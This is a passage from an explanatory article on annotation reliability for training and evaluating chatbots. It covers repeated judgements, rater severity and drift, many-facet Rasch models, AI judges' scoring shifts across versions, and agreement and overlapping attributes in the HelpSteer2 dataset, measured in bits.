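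The model also treats every mismatch as a reversal, although some participants may have switched to "about the same". In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were "about the same". If that was also true of the repeats, only 14% of participants' choices were reversals, and two judgements would share about 0.28 bits instead of 0.10. One judgement would carry at least 0.28 bits about the stable preference, so the lower figures are cautious. However, the researchers chose pairs of answers that differed substantially, and people may be less consistent about more similar answers.

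Qiu and colleagues provide a smaller test with five-point ratings. Besides the ratings of overall similarity described earlier, the eight annotators separately rated how similar two replies were in meaning and in form. They repeated 24 ratings of each kind.

| What annotators rated | Same score again | Average change in points | Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
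| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 | 0.373 |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.606 |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 | 0.329 |

No rating changed by more than one point. If annotators used all five points equally often, the two ratings would share about 1.2 bits for overall similarity and 1.4 for meaning. This is far more than in the three-day study. Memory may explain part of the difference, since the repeats came in the same session, and it may also be easier to say how similar two texts are than which one is better. Annotators were most likely to give the same rating again when they judged meaning, but they also agreed with each other least about it, so they seem to have had consistent but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning.

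An average change like those in the table isn't enough to determine the number of bits, which also depends on how widely the ratings are spread. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which annotators score several machine translations side by side, also measures consistency by the average difference between first and second scores, here out of 100. A typical change of 5 points loses little information if the translations score anywhere from 0 to 100, but loses most of it if they all score between 85 and 95.

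#### When the second rating is better

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) has many more repeats. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity and later scored them again. Each annotator's second scores correlated only moderately with her first. The two annotators' second scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.678.

This would be strange if each annotator had a fixed opinion and made random errors. Both may have learned to apply a similar standard by the second round. The choice of texts could also explain it, because the 250 included many on which annotators had strongly disagreed the first time, probably in some cases because somebody had made a large error. Agreement on those texts would then improve in a second round even if nobody had learned anything. In either case, the correlation with the first scores is a poor guide to how much information the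 second scores carry.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) gives some evidence of learning. People labelled techniques of social influence in texts before and after a long period of annotation, using categories rather than ratings. Their agreement with their own earlier labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts. Agreement between experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement between non-experts stayed about the same. The gain is small, but the study makes the sensible point that people who improve cannot agree perfectly with their earlier labels.

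### Is there a stable preference to measure?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no stable preference, whereas we have so far assumed that they have one and sometimes report it wrongly. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their answers at another time. Many apparently answered without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases people form an opinion on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, which may differ the next time.

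Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often annotators are inconsistent by finding pairs of similar items that the same person had scored out of 100. They searched PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, which contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, because most of the paired items were similar rather than identical.

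PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. Annotators' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second sounds slightly more like ordinary engineering, so she may have misunderstood it. If wording has such effects, an ordinary retest will miss them because it repeats the same words. In that case, a rating can carry many bits about an annotator's reaction to one wording but far fewer about her view of the request itself.

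Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which annotators rated exact repeats inconsistently. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to measurement faults such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled preference. They report that all the inconsistencies about generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes. But this is largely true by definition, because they distinguish non-attitudes from opinions formed on the spot by whether the content gives people a plausible reason to prefer anything. The counts reflect the researchers' interpretations and are weak evidence of what annotators were thinking.

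#### What this means for counting bits

One could reply to Ghafouri and colleagues that preferences can be probabilistic. Someone who would choose answer A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for opinions formed on the spot, but not for non-attitudes or for variation that depends on irrelevant features such as the order of the answers.

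Counting bits is compatible with this view. Kluver and colleagues cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's essay *Value elicitation: is there anything in there?*, and they define a preference as a consistent tendency to behave in a certain way, which doesn't require a number stored in anyone's head. If people choose the first answer 75% of the time for half of all pairs, and the second answer 75% of the time for the other half, each judgement carries 0.19 bits about which answer they tend to choose. If they have a non-attitude, and so no tendency either way, each judgement carries zero bits.

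The number of bits can still depend on which account is right. In the three-day study, a 20% error rate would explain the 68% agreement, but so would a mixture in which people have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Half of the random choices would match by chance, adding 32% to the 36% and again giving 68%. In this mixture, one judgement would carry 0.36 bits about whether the person prefers the first answer, the second or neither, compared with 0.28 bits about the person's preference in the first account.

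Asking a third time would not show whether people make independent errors or have no preference about many of the pairs, because both explanations predict that all three choices will agree 52% of the time. The predictions differ with four judgements. People would choose each answer twice for 15% of the pairs if they made independent errors, and for 24% if they had no preference about many of them. No study of chatbot answers seems to have collected enough repeats to check this.

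Distinguishing errors from a lack of preference matters in practice because averaging more judgements reduces the effect of errors. If someone has no preference, collecting more judgements from her will only show that she has none.

#### Noise or inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators are not simply careless, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. This is a reasonable argument against carelessness as the only cause. But someone can pass a few obvious checks without reading every item carefully, and careless readers may well be more sensitive to wording.

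PluriHarms also argues that annotators' inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. The less consistent half of its annotators gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, random errors can cause such a difference on a scale with fixed ends. If a prompt deserves 95 out of 100, an error can lower the score by much more than it can raise it, so careless annotators will give lower scores on average. The result therefore does not establish that inconsistent annotators have more permissive views, though it does show that noise can bias an average even when the annotators are unbiased.

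Repeating every judgement would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a small subset could be informative. With agreement near 68%, about 330 independent repeats would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points.

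## Differences between raters and changes in their standards

Asking people to rate the same items twice shows how consistent each person is, but two consistent people can still have different standards. Much of the research on such differences comes from examinations, where several examiners may mark the same essay and a student can miss out on a university place because one of them is strict.

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to score lower or higher than other raters. Ben is less severe than Ann because he scored each of the same three answers one point higher than she did. Central tendency is a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, as when someone with a seven-point scale gives only 3s, 4s and 5s. Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences the scores for separate attributes. For example, an annotator who enjoys a chatbot's answer may overlook a wrong date and give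 the answer a 5 for correctness. Drift is a change over time in a rater's severity or use of the scale, as when an essay that would have received a 4 on Monday gets a 3 on Friday.

Subtracting Ben's leniency corrects his scores. Central tendency is harder to correct because it loses information. A rater who uses only three of seven points can convey at most 1.58 bits per rating, instead of 2.81. Halo is hard even to detect, since answers that are good in one way are often good in others. The correlations between attributes in HelpSteer2, for example, could come from halo, from the answers themselves, or from both.

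### Separating the rater from the work

If Ann's essays average 3 and Ben's average 4, Ben may be more lenient, or he may have received better essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre described in 1989, estimates severity and quality together. It compares the probability of each score with that of the score just below it:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − task difficulty − rater severity − thresholdₖ

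Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and the logarithm is natural. The threshold is the added difficulty of getting a k rather than the score below. Suppose an essay has a quality of 1, the task has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds are 0.5, so if she gives the essay a 3 or a 4, the probability that it is a 4 is 62%. For a rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 38%.

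The model can separate severity from quality only if raters mark some of the same essays. If Ann and Ben have no essays in common, the model could treat Ben as a point more lenient and all his essays as a point worse, and it would predict the same scores. But if they mark the same 20 essays and Ben's scores are about a point higher, the quality of the essays cannot explain the gap. If Ben also shares some essays with Carla, the model can compare Ann with Carla through him.

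In some examinations each essay gets only one mark, so no two examiners mark the same essay. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination*, solved this by giving examiners copies of the same benchmark essays, whose scores a panel of experienced examiners had already agreed on.

Once the model includes severity, raters do not have to agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that each rater should interpret the questions consistently, and that raters with very different severities should give the same comment different ratings. This is right as long as somebody records who gave each rating. But a single severity value cannot describe a rater who is strict about grammar and lenient about facts.

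The thresholds can also show whether raters use all the scale points properly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fitted the model to nine AI models' ratings of social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, so at least one of the five answers was never the most likely, however hateful the comment. Yet the AI models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.758), so high agreement does not guarantee that every scale point is useful.

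Human raters also had trouble with the genocide question, and the dataset's creators merged its five answer options into two. Merging options can make the ratings fit the model better, but an option that is never the most likely choice may still carry information.

### What severity costs in bits

Suppose the quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1, raters' random errors have a variance of 0.6, and severity varies between raters with a variance of 0.2. (These figures are chosen for illustration.) If nobody knows who gave a rating, severity is part of the noise, and under the bell-curve model one rating carries

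½ log₂(1.8 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58 bits

If each rater's severity is known and subtracted, the rating carries

½ log₂(1.6 / 0.6) ≈ 0.71 bits

The correction increases the information by about a fifth without any new ratings. Adding a second rater for each answer would increase it more, to 0.90 bits even without the correction, but would double the cost.

A rater's severity is easy to estimate if answers go to raters at random, because then the difference between that rater's average and everyone else's mainly reflects severity and chance. Subtracting the estimated severity gives 0.65 bits per rating with 20 ratings from each rater, and 0.70 with 100, which is nearly the maximum.

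When one rater scores both answers in a comparison, her severity shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. In the example above, one rating of each answer puts the pair in the right order 79% of the time if both ratings come from the same rater, and 77% if they come from different raters. The difference is small because most of the error is random.

Under the Rasch model for thumbs up or down, a rater's severity cancels out exactly when she rates two answers to the same question and gives a thumbs up to only one. The odds that the first answer got it are e^(q₁ − q₂) to 1, where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of the two answers. This is the same as the Bradley–Terry formula for comparisons. Comparisons do not remove every difference between raters, though. When raters also report how strong their preference is, some say "much better" more readily than others.

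### How much examiners differ

*A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) analysed the marks of 38,910 essays from Slovenia's national school-leaving examination between 2010 and 2014. The 221 examiners were trained teachers, and two of them marked each essay from 0 to 50. In the paper's model, a mark is the essay's quality plus the examiner's severity plus random error, rounded to a whole point.

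By one estimate, a single examiner's mark is typically 3 points away from the essay's true quality, and at least 7 points away for one essay in ten. Correcting for how severe examiners are would reduce these figures to 2 and 6, so random inconsistency matters more than severity. With two examiners, correcting for severity helps about as much as adding a third examiner.

If the errors in these results follow a bell curve, their variance is about 18, of which about 5 comes from severity. The variance of the marks is about 55. By a rough calculation, one mark therefore carries about 0.8 bits about the quality of the essay, and correcting for severity would raise this to about 0.95. The 51-point scale has a nominal capacity of 5.67 bits, so even trained examiners transmit only about a seventh of that.

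Relative to the spread of marks for each criterion, examiners' errors were largest for style and structure. They were smaller for content and syntax, which are probably easier to define. Examiners who were generous with bonus points for language also tended to be generous with them for content. Zupanc and Štrumbelj could not tell whether this was general leniency or a kind of halo effect.

The effect of examiners' severity differs greatly between examinations. In the research that Zupanc and Štrumbelj review, the most lenient examiners in one examination gave almost 4 points more out of 30 than the most severe. In another, the effect of severity was only 1.26 points out of 100.

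### Drift

Drift does the most harm when a company compares batches of ratings from different dates. Suppose annotators score an old chatbot's answers in January and a new chatbot's answers in June. The new answers are better by 0.1 standard deviations of quality, but the annotators have become stricter by 0.3. The new chatbot will score 0.2 lower on average, and collecting more ratings will only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. A reward model trained on both batches may learn to penalise whatever is distinctive about the new chatbot's style.

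The number of bits hardly reflects this danger. If half of the ratings come from each month, the shift adds only 0.02 to the error variance, and each rating carries 0.69 bits instead of 0.71. Shuffling old and new answers together and having the same people rate them in June would avoid the error.

#### Over days

Such a shift is realistic. Zupanc and Štrumbelj report that Congdon and McQueen found in 2000 that the score of a student of average ability differed between marking days by 0.14 points, or 24% of a standard deviation. The shift of 0.3 in the example is also 24% of the ratings' standard deviation. Among other studies that followed examiners for three to seven days, some found changes in severity, one found that examiners moved towards the average, and one found no drift.

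Raters' accuracy and their use of particular scores can change over time, as can their severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied examiners marking the 2002 Advanced Placement English literature examination, which American high-school students take for college credit. Some examiners' accuracy changed significantly as marking went on, and others began to use the scale differently.

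Ratings can lose far more information when raters become less accurate than when they become more or less severe. If the variance of random error rose from 0.6 to 0.9, each rating would carry 0.54 bits instead of 0.71. No correction could recover the lost information, whereas a known change in severity can be subtracted from the ratings.

A statistician can track changes in raters' severity by giving each rater a separate severity for each day in the Rasch model. With few ratings per day these estimates are noisy, so it helps to assume that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's. Each day's estimate then also uses ratings from neighbouring days, and the model can still allow some raters to change faster than others.

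#### Over months and years

Corrections for rater strictness can go out of date. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied four components of a clinical skills examination for American medical licensing. They estimated each rater's strictness at one point in time and used the estimates to adjust ratings from the following months. The adjustments became substantially less useful, and in some cases eventually did more harm than good.

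A short calculation shows how this can happen. If severity has a variance of 0.2 at both times and the old and current severities correlate at c, subtracting the old severity leaves a variance of 2 × 0.2 × (1 − c). The table uses the same quality and random error as before.

| Correlation between old and current severity | Severity variance after correction | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
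| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

At a correlation of 0.5 the correction gives no gain, and below that it adds more error than it removes. Subtracting only part of the old estimate is safer. At a correlation of 0.5, subtracting half the estimate gives 0.61 bits, a small gain.

In the Slovenian examination, examiners' estimated severities in different years correlated at 0.37 to 0.55, which is close to the break-even point. Severity persisted to some extent, since 95 of the 221 examiners were on the same side of the average in every year they marked. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed examiners of English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014 and found that their individual characteristics were not stable, which made them difficult but not impossible to predict from one examination to the next.

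Zupanc and Štrumbelj found no noticeable drift in how biased or unreliable examiners were as they gained experience. But their model sets the average severity to zero in each year, so it could not detect all the examiners becoming stricter together. Such a shift would mislead a company comparing ratings from January with ratings from June.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes how the company's researchers used responses already scored by experts to check for drift in raters' standards. The study covered a testing programme in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly stricter for some traits and moderately more lenient for others. Drift changed students' final scores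 by less than one point on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

This is good evidence that drift can be harmless in a well-run programme, although the researchers were assessing their own industry. The final scores also combine many items, so opposite changes in raters' standards can partly cancel out, unlike in a single helpfulness rating.

When drift matters, one remedy is to have this year's raters score some of last year's work again. Because the work has not changed, any systematic change in its scores must come from the raters. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* uses such a re-score of the first year's tests to put two years of a statewide assessment on the same scale. Items used this way are called anchor items.

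### Correcting annotators' ratings

Exam boards train their raters carefully and often keep them for years, but AI companies may rely on small groups of temporary annotators, so one unusually strict person can have a larger effect. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings OpenAI had collected for summaries of news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality on seven-point scales.

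Their version of the model gives each rater her own thresholds, so it can detect central tendency. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, a summary has to be exceptionally good or bad before she gives it an extreme score. One rater stood out as both severe and reluctant to use the ends of the scale.

T5 scored highest among the AI models in the raw averages. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores were misleading, and that some models looked good only because lenient raters had scored them.

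There are two reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so differences in their severity should have largely cancelled out in the raw averages. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model separately for each source, because a joint version did not work. Separate fits may have different zero points, which can create differences between sources that have nothing to do with quality. They call the work a proof of concept. A good test would be whether the corrected scores predict new raters' ratings better than the raw scores do.

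### AI judges

Developers also use language models as raters, usually by giving them a scoring guide and asking for a number. These models can be severe or lenient too. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine AI models on a scale calibrated with human ratings and found that all of them called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to do so, and the change was significant for four of them.

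In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) carried out a larger audit, with 12 judges and 2,377 student essays. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from four tasks. Each judge scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before scoring the English essays. Sunkavalli could therefore compare the judges directly, without a statistical model to fill in missing scores.

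As with Ann and Ben, correlation ignores differences in the judges' average scores. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their averages differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.50) scored essays 30 points higher than humans on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (correlation 0.53) scored them 189 points lower.

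The human scores came from essay-correction websites that did not identify their raters, so it is uncertain which judges are too strict, but the gap between the judges does not depend on those scores. The two trained humans who scored each English essay differed by at most 1% of the scale on average, while the judges differed by 15% to 33%.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changed the ranking of judges by their agreement with humans, measured by weighted kappa. The correction reordered some judges, but no more than chance could explain. Severity clearly matters for pass marks, but there is no good evidence that it matters for choosing a judge.

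#### Changes of version

An AI judge's standards can change abruptly when its developer releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the Portuguese essays, and the average score changed significantly in all five.

| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
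| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. Agreement with humans also changed in four of the five cases, rising in two and falling in two, so newer versions did not consistently agree better. This contradicts Sunkavalli's prediction that such changes would be "silent", with severity shifting while agreement stayed the same.

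#### Halo

The audit's results on halo are inconclusive. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores for different criteria that remains after the Rasch model accounts for the essay's overall quality. The first comparison, which used Portuguese essays for the judges and English essays for the humans, suggested that the judges had more halo (0.26 on average, compared with 0.15).

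When AI judges and humans scored the same English essays, the result reversed. On one task, the judges' median was 0.19 and the humans' figures were 0.36 and 0.47. On another, the judges' median was 0.37 and the humans' figures were 0.53 and 0.59. But the same humans' figures were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only their own ratings. Because the measure depends so strongly on which other raters are in the model, we can't use it to tell whether AI judges have more halo than people.

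Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 among six cheaper models. This suggests that part of the halo comes from producing all the scores at once, but it does not show that the separate scores are more accurate.

#### Why repeated calls do not make a judge accurate

Averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls can remove only the variance between those calls, which is 8% of the total for the Portuguese scores in Sunkavalli's data. Differences between essays account for 60%, differences in judges' severity for 17%, and individual judges' reactions to particular essays or topics for 15%.

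The table converts these shares into bits with the bell-curve formula, taking "quality" to mean the verdict the judges have in common. The figures in bits are not from the paper.

| Score from one judge | Bits about the shared verdict |
|---|---|
| One call | 0.66 |
| Average of unlimited calls | 0.76 |
| One call, corrected for severity | 0.92 |
| Average of unlimited calls, corrected for severity | 1.15 |

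Correcting one call for severity therefore helps more than making any number of further calls. The judges may also share errors. Their correlations with the human scores correspond to only 0.18 to 0.27 bits of information about those scores, although the human scores also contain errors.

Developers can make a judge almost perfectly repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. One judge then gave identical scores every time, so its test-retest reliability was perfect even though its scores contained errors. On the English essays, Sunkavalli compared each judge's typical error with the typical difference between the two trained humans. Even with three calls per essay, the best judge's error was smaller than the human difference on only one of the four tasks.

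#### Anchor essays

A simple way to correct a judge's severity is to have it score anchor essays that humans have already scored, then shift its scores by the average difference. On Portuguese essays not used for the correction, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line between the judge's scores and the human scores reduced it to 154, though the advantage over the simple shift could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors, and the remaining error comes largely from disagreements about particular essays.

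One fixed correction may not suit every essay. On two of the four English tasks, the judges were relatively harsher on better essays, so a correction that was right on average would still leave strong essays scored too low. On another task, the judges were relatively harsher on weaker essays. Paraphrasing the English scoring guide also changed which judges were most severe. The anchors should therefore cover the full range of quality, and the judge should score them with the same instructions as the other essays.

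Anchor essays can also reveal a change of version. If the old and new versions scored the same 20 essays, the comparison would reveal each of the four larger shifts in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift takes about 100 essays. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchor essays almost eliminated the false 133-point decline.

Even corrected scores can be too inaccurate for important decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays, taking the human scores as correct. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its results were still wrong.

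## Agreement and overlapping attributes in reward-model datasets

A company that trains a reward model can estimate how much information its ratings carry by measuring how well its annotators agree. HelpSteer2 is a good worked example because Wang and colleagues published the weighted kappa for five attributes at three stages of the project, though developers have released larger datasets since it came out in 2024. The figures in brackets, which are not from the paper, are bits per rating from the bell-curve formula, −½ log₂(1 − r), with kappa in place of r.

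| Attribute | First ratings | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 (0.45) | 0.706 (0.88) | 0.791 (1.13) |
| Correctness | 0.472 (0.46) | 0.715 (0.91) | 0.793 (1.14) |
| Coherence | 0.169 (0.13) | 0.387 (0.35) | 0.428 (0.40) |
| Complexity | 0.293 (0.25) | 0.416 (0.39) | 0.427 (0.40) |
| Verbosity | 0.342 (0.30) | 0.536 (0.55) | 0.548 (0.57) |
| Sum of bits | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

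Five five-point scores can carry at most 11.6 bits, so even the final dataset seems to carry less than a third of that. The true figure is lower, partly because of how the researchers raised agreement and partly because the five attributes overlap.

Several changes separate the first column from the second. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for awkward cases, such as whether a coherence score should reflect earlier turns in the conversation. Three annotators scored each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The average answer had 3.41 annotators, so about a fifth of the answers had five, if none had four. The researchers then kept only the three annotations that agreed most. The contractor, Scale AI, also removed work by annotators it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others, and at least two people reviewed every annotation.

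For the final dataset, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Over the whole project, they and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations.

### Selecting the ratings that agree

Clearer guidelines can make annotators more reliable. Discarding the ratings that disagree raises kappa even if nobody has become any better at judging answers.

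Suppose three annotators ignore the answers and pick scores from 0 to 4 at random. In 48% of cases, two of their scores will be more than 2 points apart. If the company discards those cases, the remaining scores have a weighted kappa of 0.50, for which the formula gives half a bit per rating, even though the scores carry no information. Keeping the three closest of five ratings can be even more misleading on a short scale. If five people give thumbs up or down by tossing coins, at least three always agree, so the ratings the company keeps will always match.

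HelpSteer2 is far from this extreme, since its final filter removed about 10% of the samples rather than 48%, but the effect is still visible in the table. The filter changed no scores, but the apparent information in a helpfulness rating rose by 0.25 bits. The filter used only the helpfulness ratings, and complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness, gained only 0.01 and 0.02 bits.

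The remaining answers may really be easier to judge, in which case a new annotator would agree with the earlier annotators on them more often than average. This is little help to a company planning its next round of ratings, because the company can't tell which answers are easy until several people have rated them.

The first figure, 0.465, is therefore a better guide than 0.706 for a new helpfulness rating, though it may be too low for annotators who have the clearer guidelines. The two figures correspond to 0.45 and 0.88 bits of information per rating. Agreement on coherence more than doubled in the same period, which suggests that some of the early disagreement came from an unclear question. We can't tell how much from the published figures, because the guidelines changed at the same stage that the researchers began selecting ratings.

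### Counting the same information twice

Adding up the bits for five attributes assumes that the scores are independent. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so anyone who knows one score can closely predict the other.

If the errors in two ratings are independent, and each rating depends only on its own quality and its own error, the information that the two carry together is

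I(R₁,R₂;Q₁,Q₂) = I(R₁;Q₁) + I(R₂;Q₂) − I(R₁;R₂)

The last term is the information the ratings share, which the simple sum counts twice. In the middle column of the table, both attributes have a reliability of about 0.71. If helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, one rating of each would correlate at 0.71 and share 0.51 bits, so together they would carry 1.28 bits instead of 1.79.

Helpfulness overlaps less with the other attributes, with correlations of 0.50 for coherence, 0.18 for complexity and 0.06 for verbosity. Allowing for these removes about another 0.1 bits. The five scores then carry about 2.5 bits in total, not 3.1. With the kappas from the first ratings, the same calculation gives about 1.4 bits. Both totals are probably still a little high, because they ignore overlaps that don't involve helpfulness, such as any tendency for complex answers to be long.

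The five scores therefore carry about three times as much information as a helpfulness score alone. They average 0.3 to 0.5 bits each, compared with 1.2 bits per rating for the listeners who judged sounds that varied in six ways. In the higher estimate, almost 1 of the 2.5 bits concerns complexity and verbosity, which reveal little about whether an answer is good.

### Real overlap and shared errors

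Some of the overlap between helpfulness and correctness is real. The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and define correctness to include covering everything the user asked for, so an answer that fails on correctness can hardly be helpful. In one example from the guidelines, a reply to someone who wants to prevent and treat eczema says the condition may be a sign of a tainted soul and recommends spiritual guidance. The reply gets 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness.

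A reply can still get different ratings for the two attributes. Another example is a yes-or-no question on whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The reply "No" gets 4 for both attributes. A reply that says the same thing in a full sentence gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness.

Halo would also raise the correlation, but by making the errors correlate. If the errors were independent, two scores could not correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities, even if they measured the same quality, so a higher correlation would suggest correlated errors. For single ratings from the final dataset, this limit is 0.79.

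The published scores may be averages, however, which are more reliable. For a later dataset of comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe averaging the three ratings that agreed most and rounding the result. If HelpSteer2's scores are also averages of three, their reliability is

3 × 0.791 / (1 + 2 × 0.791) ≈ 0.92

and the ceiling is 0.92 too. Rounding would lower it slightly. The actual correlation of 0.943 is above the ceiling either way, and with more than 21,000 answers the excess is too large to be chance. The true ceiling is also lower than 0.92, because selection inflated the kappas. An annotator's errors on the two attributes must therefore be correlated.

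The original HelpSteer dataset provides a stronger test. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.85 between helpfulness and correctness, and Wang and colleagues say that only one annotator scored each answer. If the errors in an annotator's two scores were independent, the scores would need a reliability of at least 0.85 to produce this correlation. HelpSteer2's annotators worked from similar guidelines, and their reliability was about 0.47 at first and still below 0.80 after all the filtering. If the 2023 scores had a reliability of 0.47, the correlation between the errors must have been at least 0.72, and if they had a reliability of 0.79, it must have been at least 0.30.

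These shared errors can have causes other than halo. A lenient annotator scores both attributes too high. So does an annotator who misses a wrong date, but there the mistake about correctness causes the mistake about helpfulness, whereas with halo the judgment of helpfulness distorts the judgment of correctness. Having different people score the two attributes would show how much of the correlation comes from shared errors, but not what caused those errors.

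For counting bits, the cause matters less than whether annotators agree on the gap between the two scores. If they agree that some answers are more correct than helpful, the second score adds information, even if both scores contain the same error. If the gap is mostly noise, the second score is at best another measurement of the same attribute. At worst, when the errors are also identical, it adds nothing, and the pair carries about 0.9 bits instead of 1.28. A company with several annotators per answer could check for agreement by subtracting one score from the other and calculating the kappa of the differences.

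### Bunched scores

Coherence has a kappa of only 0.428 in the final dataset, which makes it look as though annotators judged it carelessly. But kappa depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how accurate the annotators are. The published standard deviations make it possible to separate the two. If the scores are averages of three ratings with standard deviation S, a single rating has a variance of

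V = S² / (κ + (1 − κ)/3)

and the error accounts for a share 1 − κ of it. The last column below gives the standard deviation of that error, which is calculated here and is not in the paper.

| Attribute | Average score | Standard deviation | Weighted kappa | Typical error of one rating, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.791 | 0.63 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.793 | 0.62 |
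| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.428 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.427 | 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.548 | 0.61 |

The typical error is almost the same for all five attributes. Annotators seem to have been about as precise on coherence as on helpfulness, and the kappa for coherence is low because nearly all the answers were coherent. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the scale stops at 4, which limits the errors on coherent answers, and the final filter removed the largest disagreements about helpfulness. Still, there is no sign that training annotators better on coherence would raise its kappa to the level of helpfulness.

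Ratings can bunch more tightly near the top of the scale as chatbots improve. The average coherence score rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, whose answers came from stronger models, and the standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. A rating scale can therefore become much less informative within a year, even though the annotators are just as careful. Finer distinctions at the top of the scale might help, if annotators can make them consistently.

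#### Bunching at both ends

Scores can also cluster at the two ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge the questions that peer reviewers ask about research papers. In a pilot, they themselves scored questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. After a quarter of the annotations, more than 85% of their ratings were 1s or 5s, so they switched to a yes-or-no answer for each attribute.

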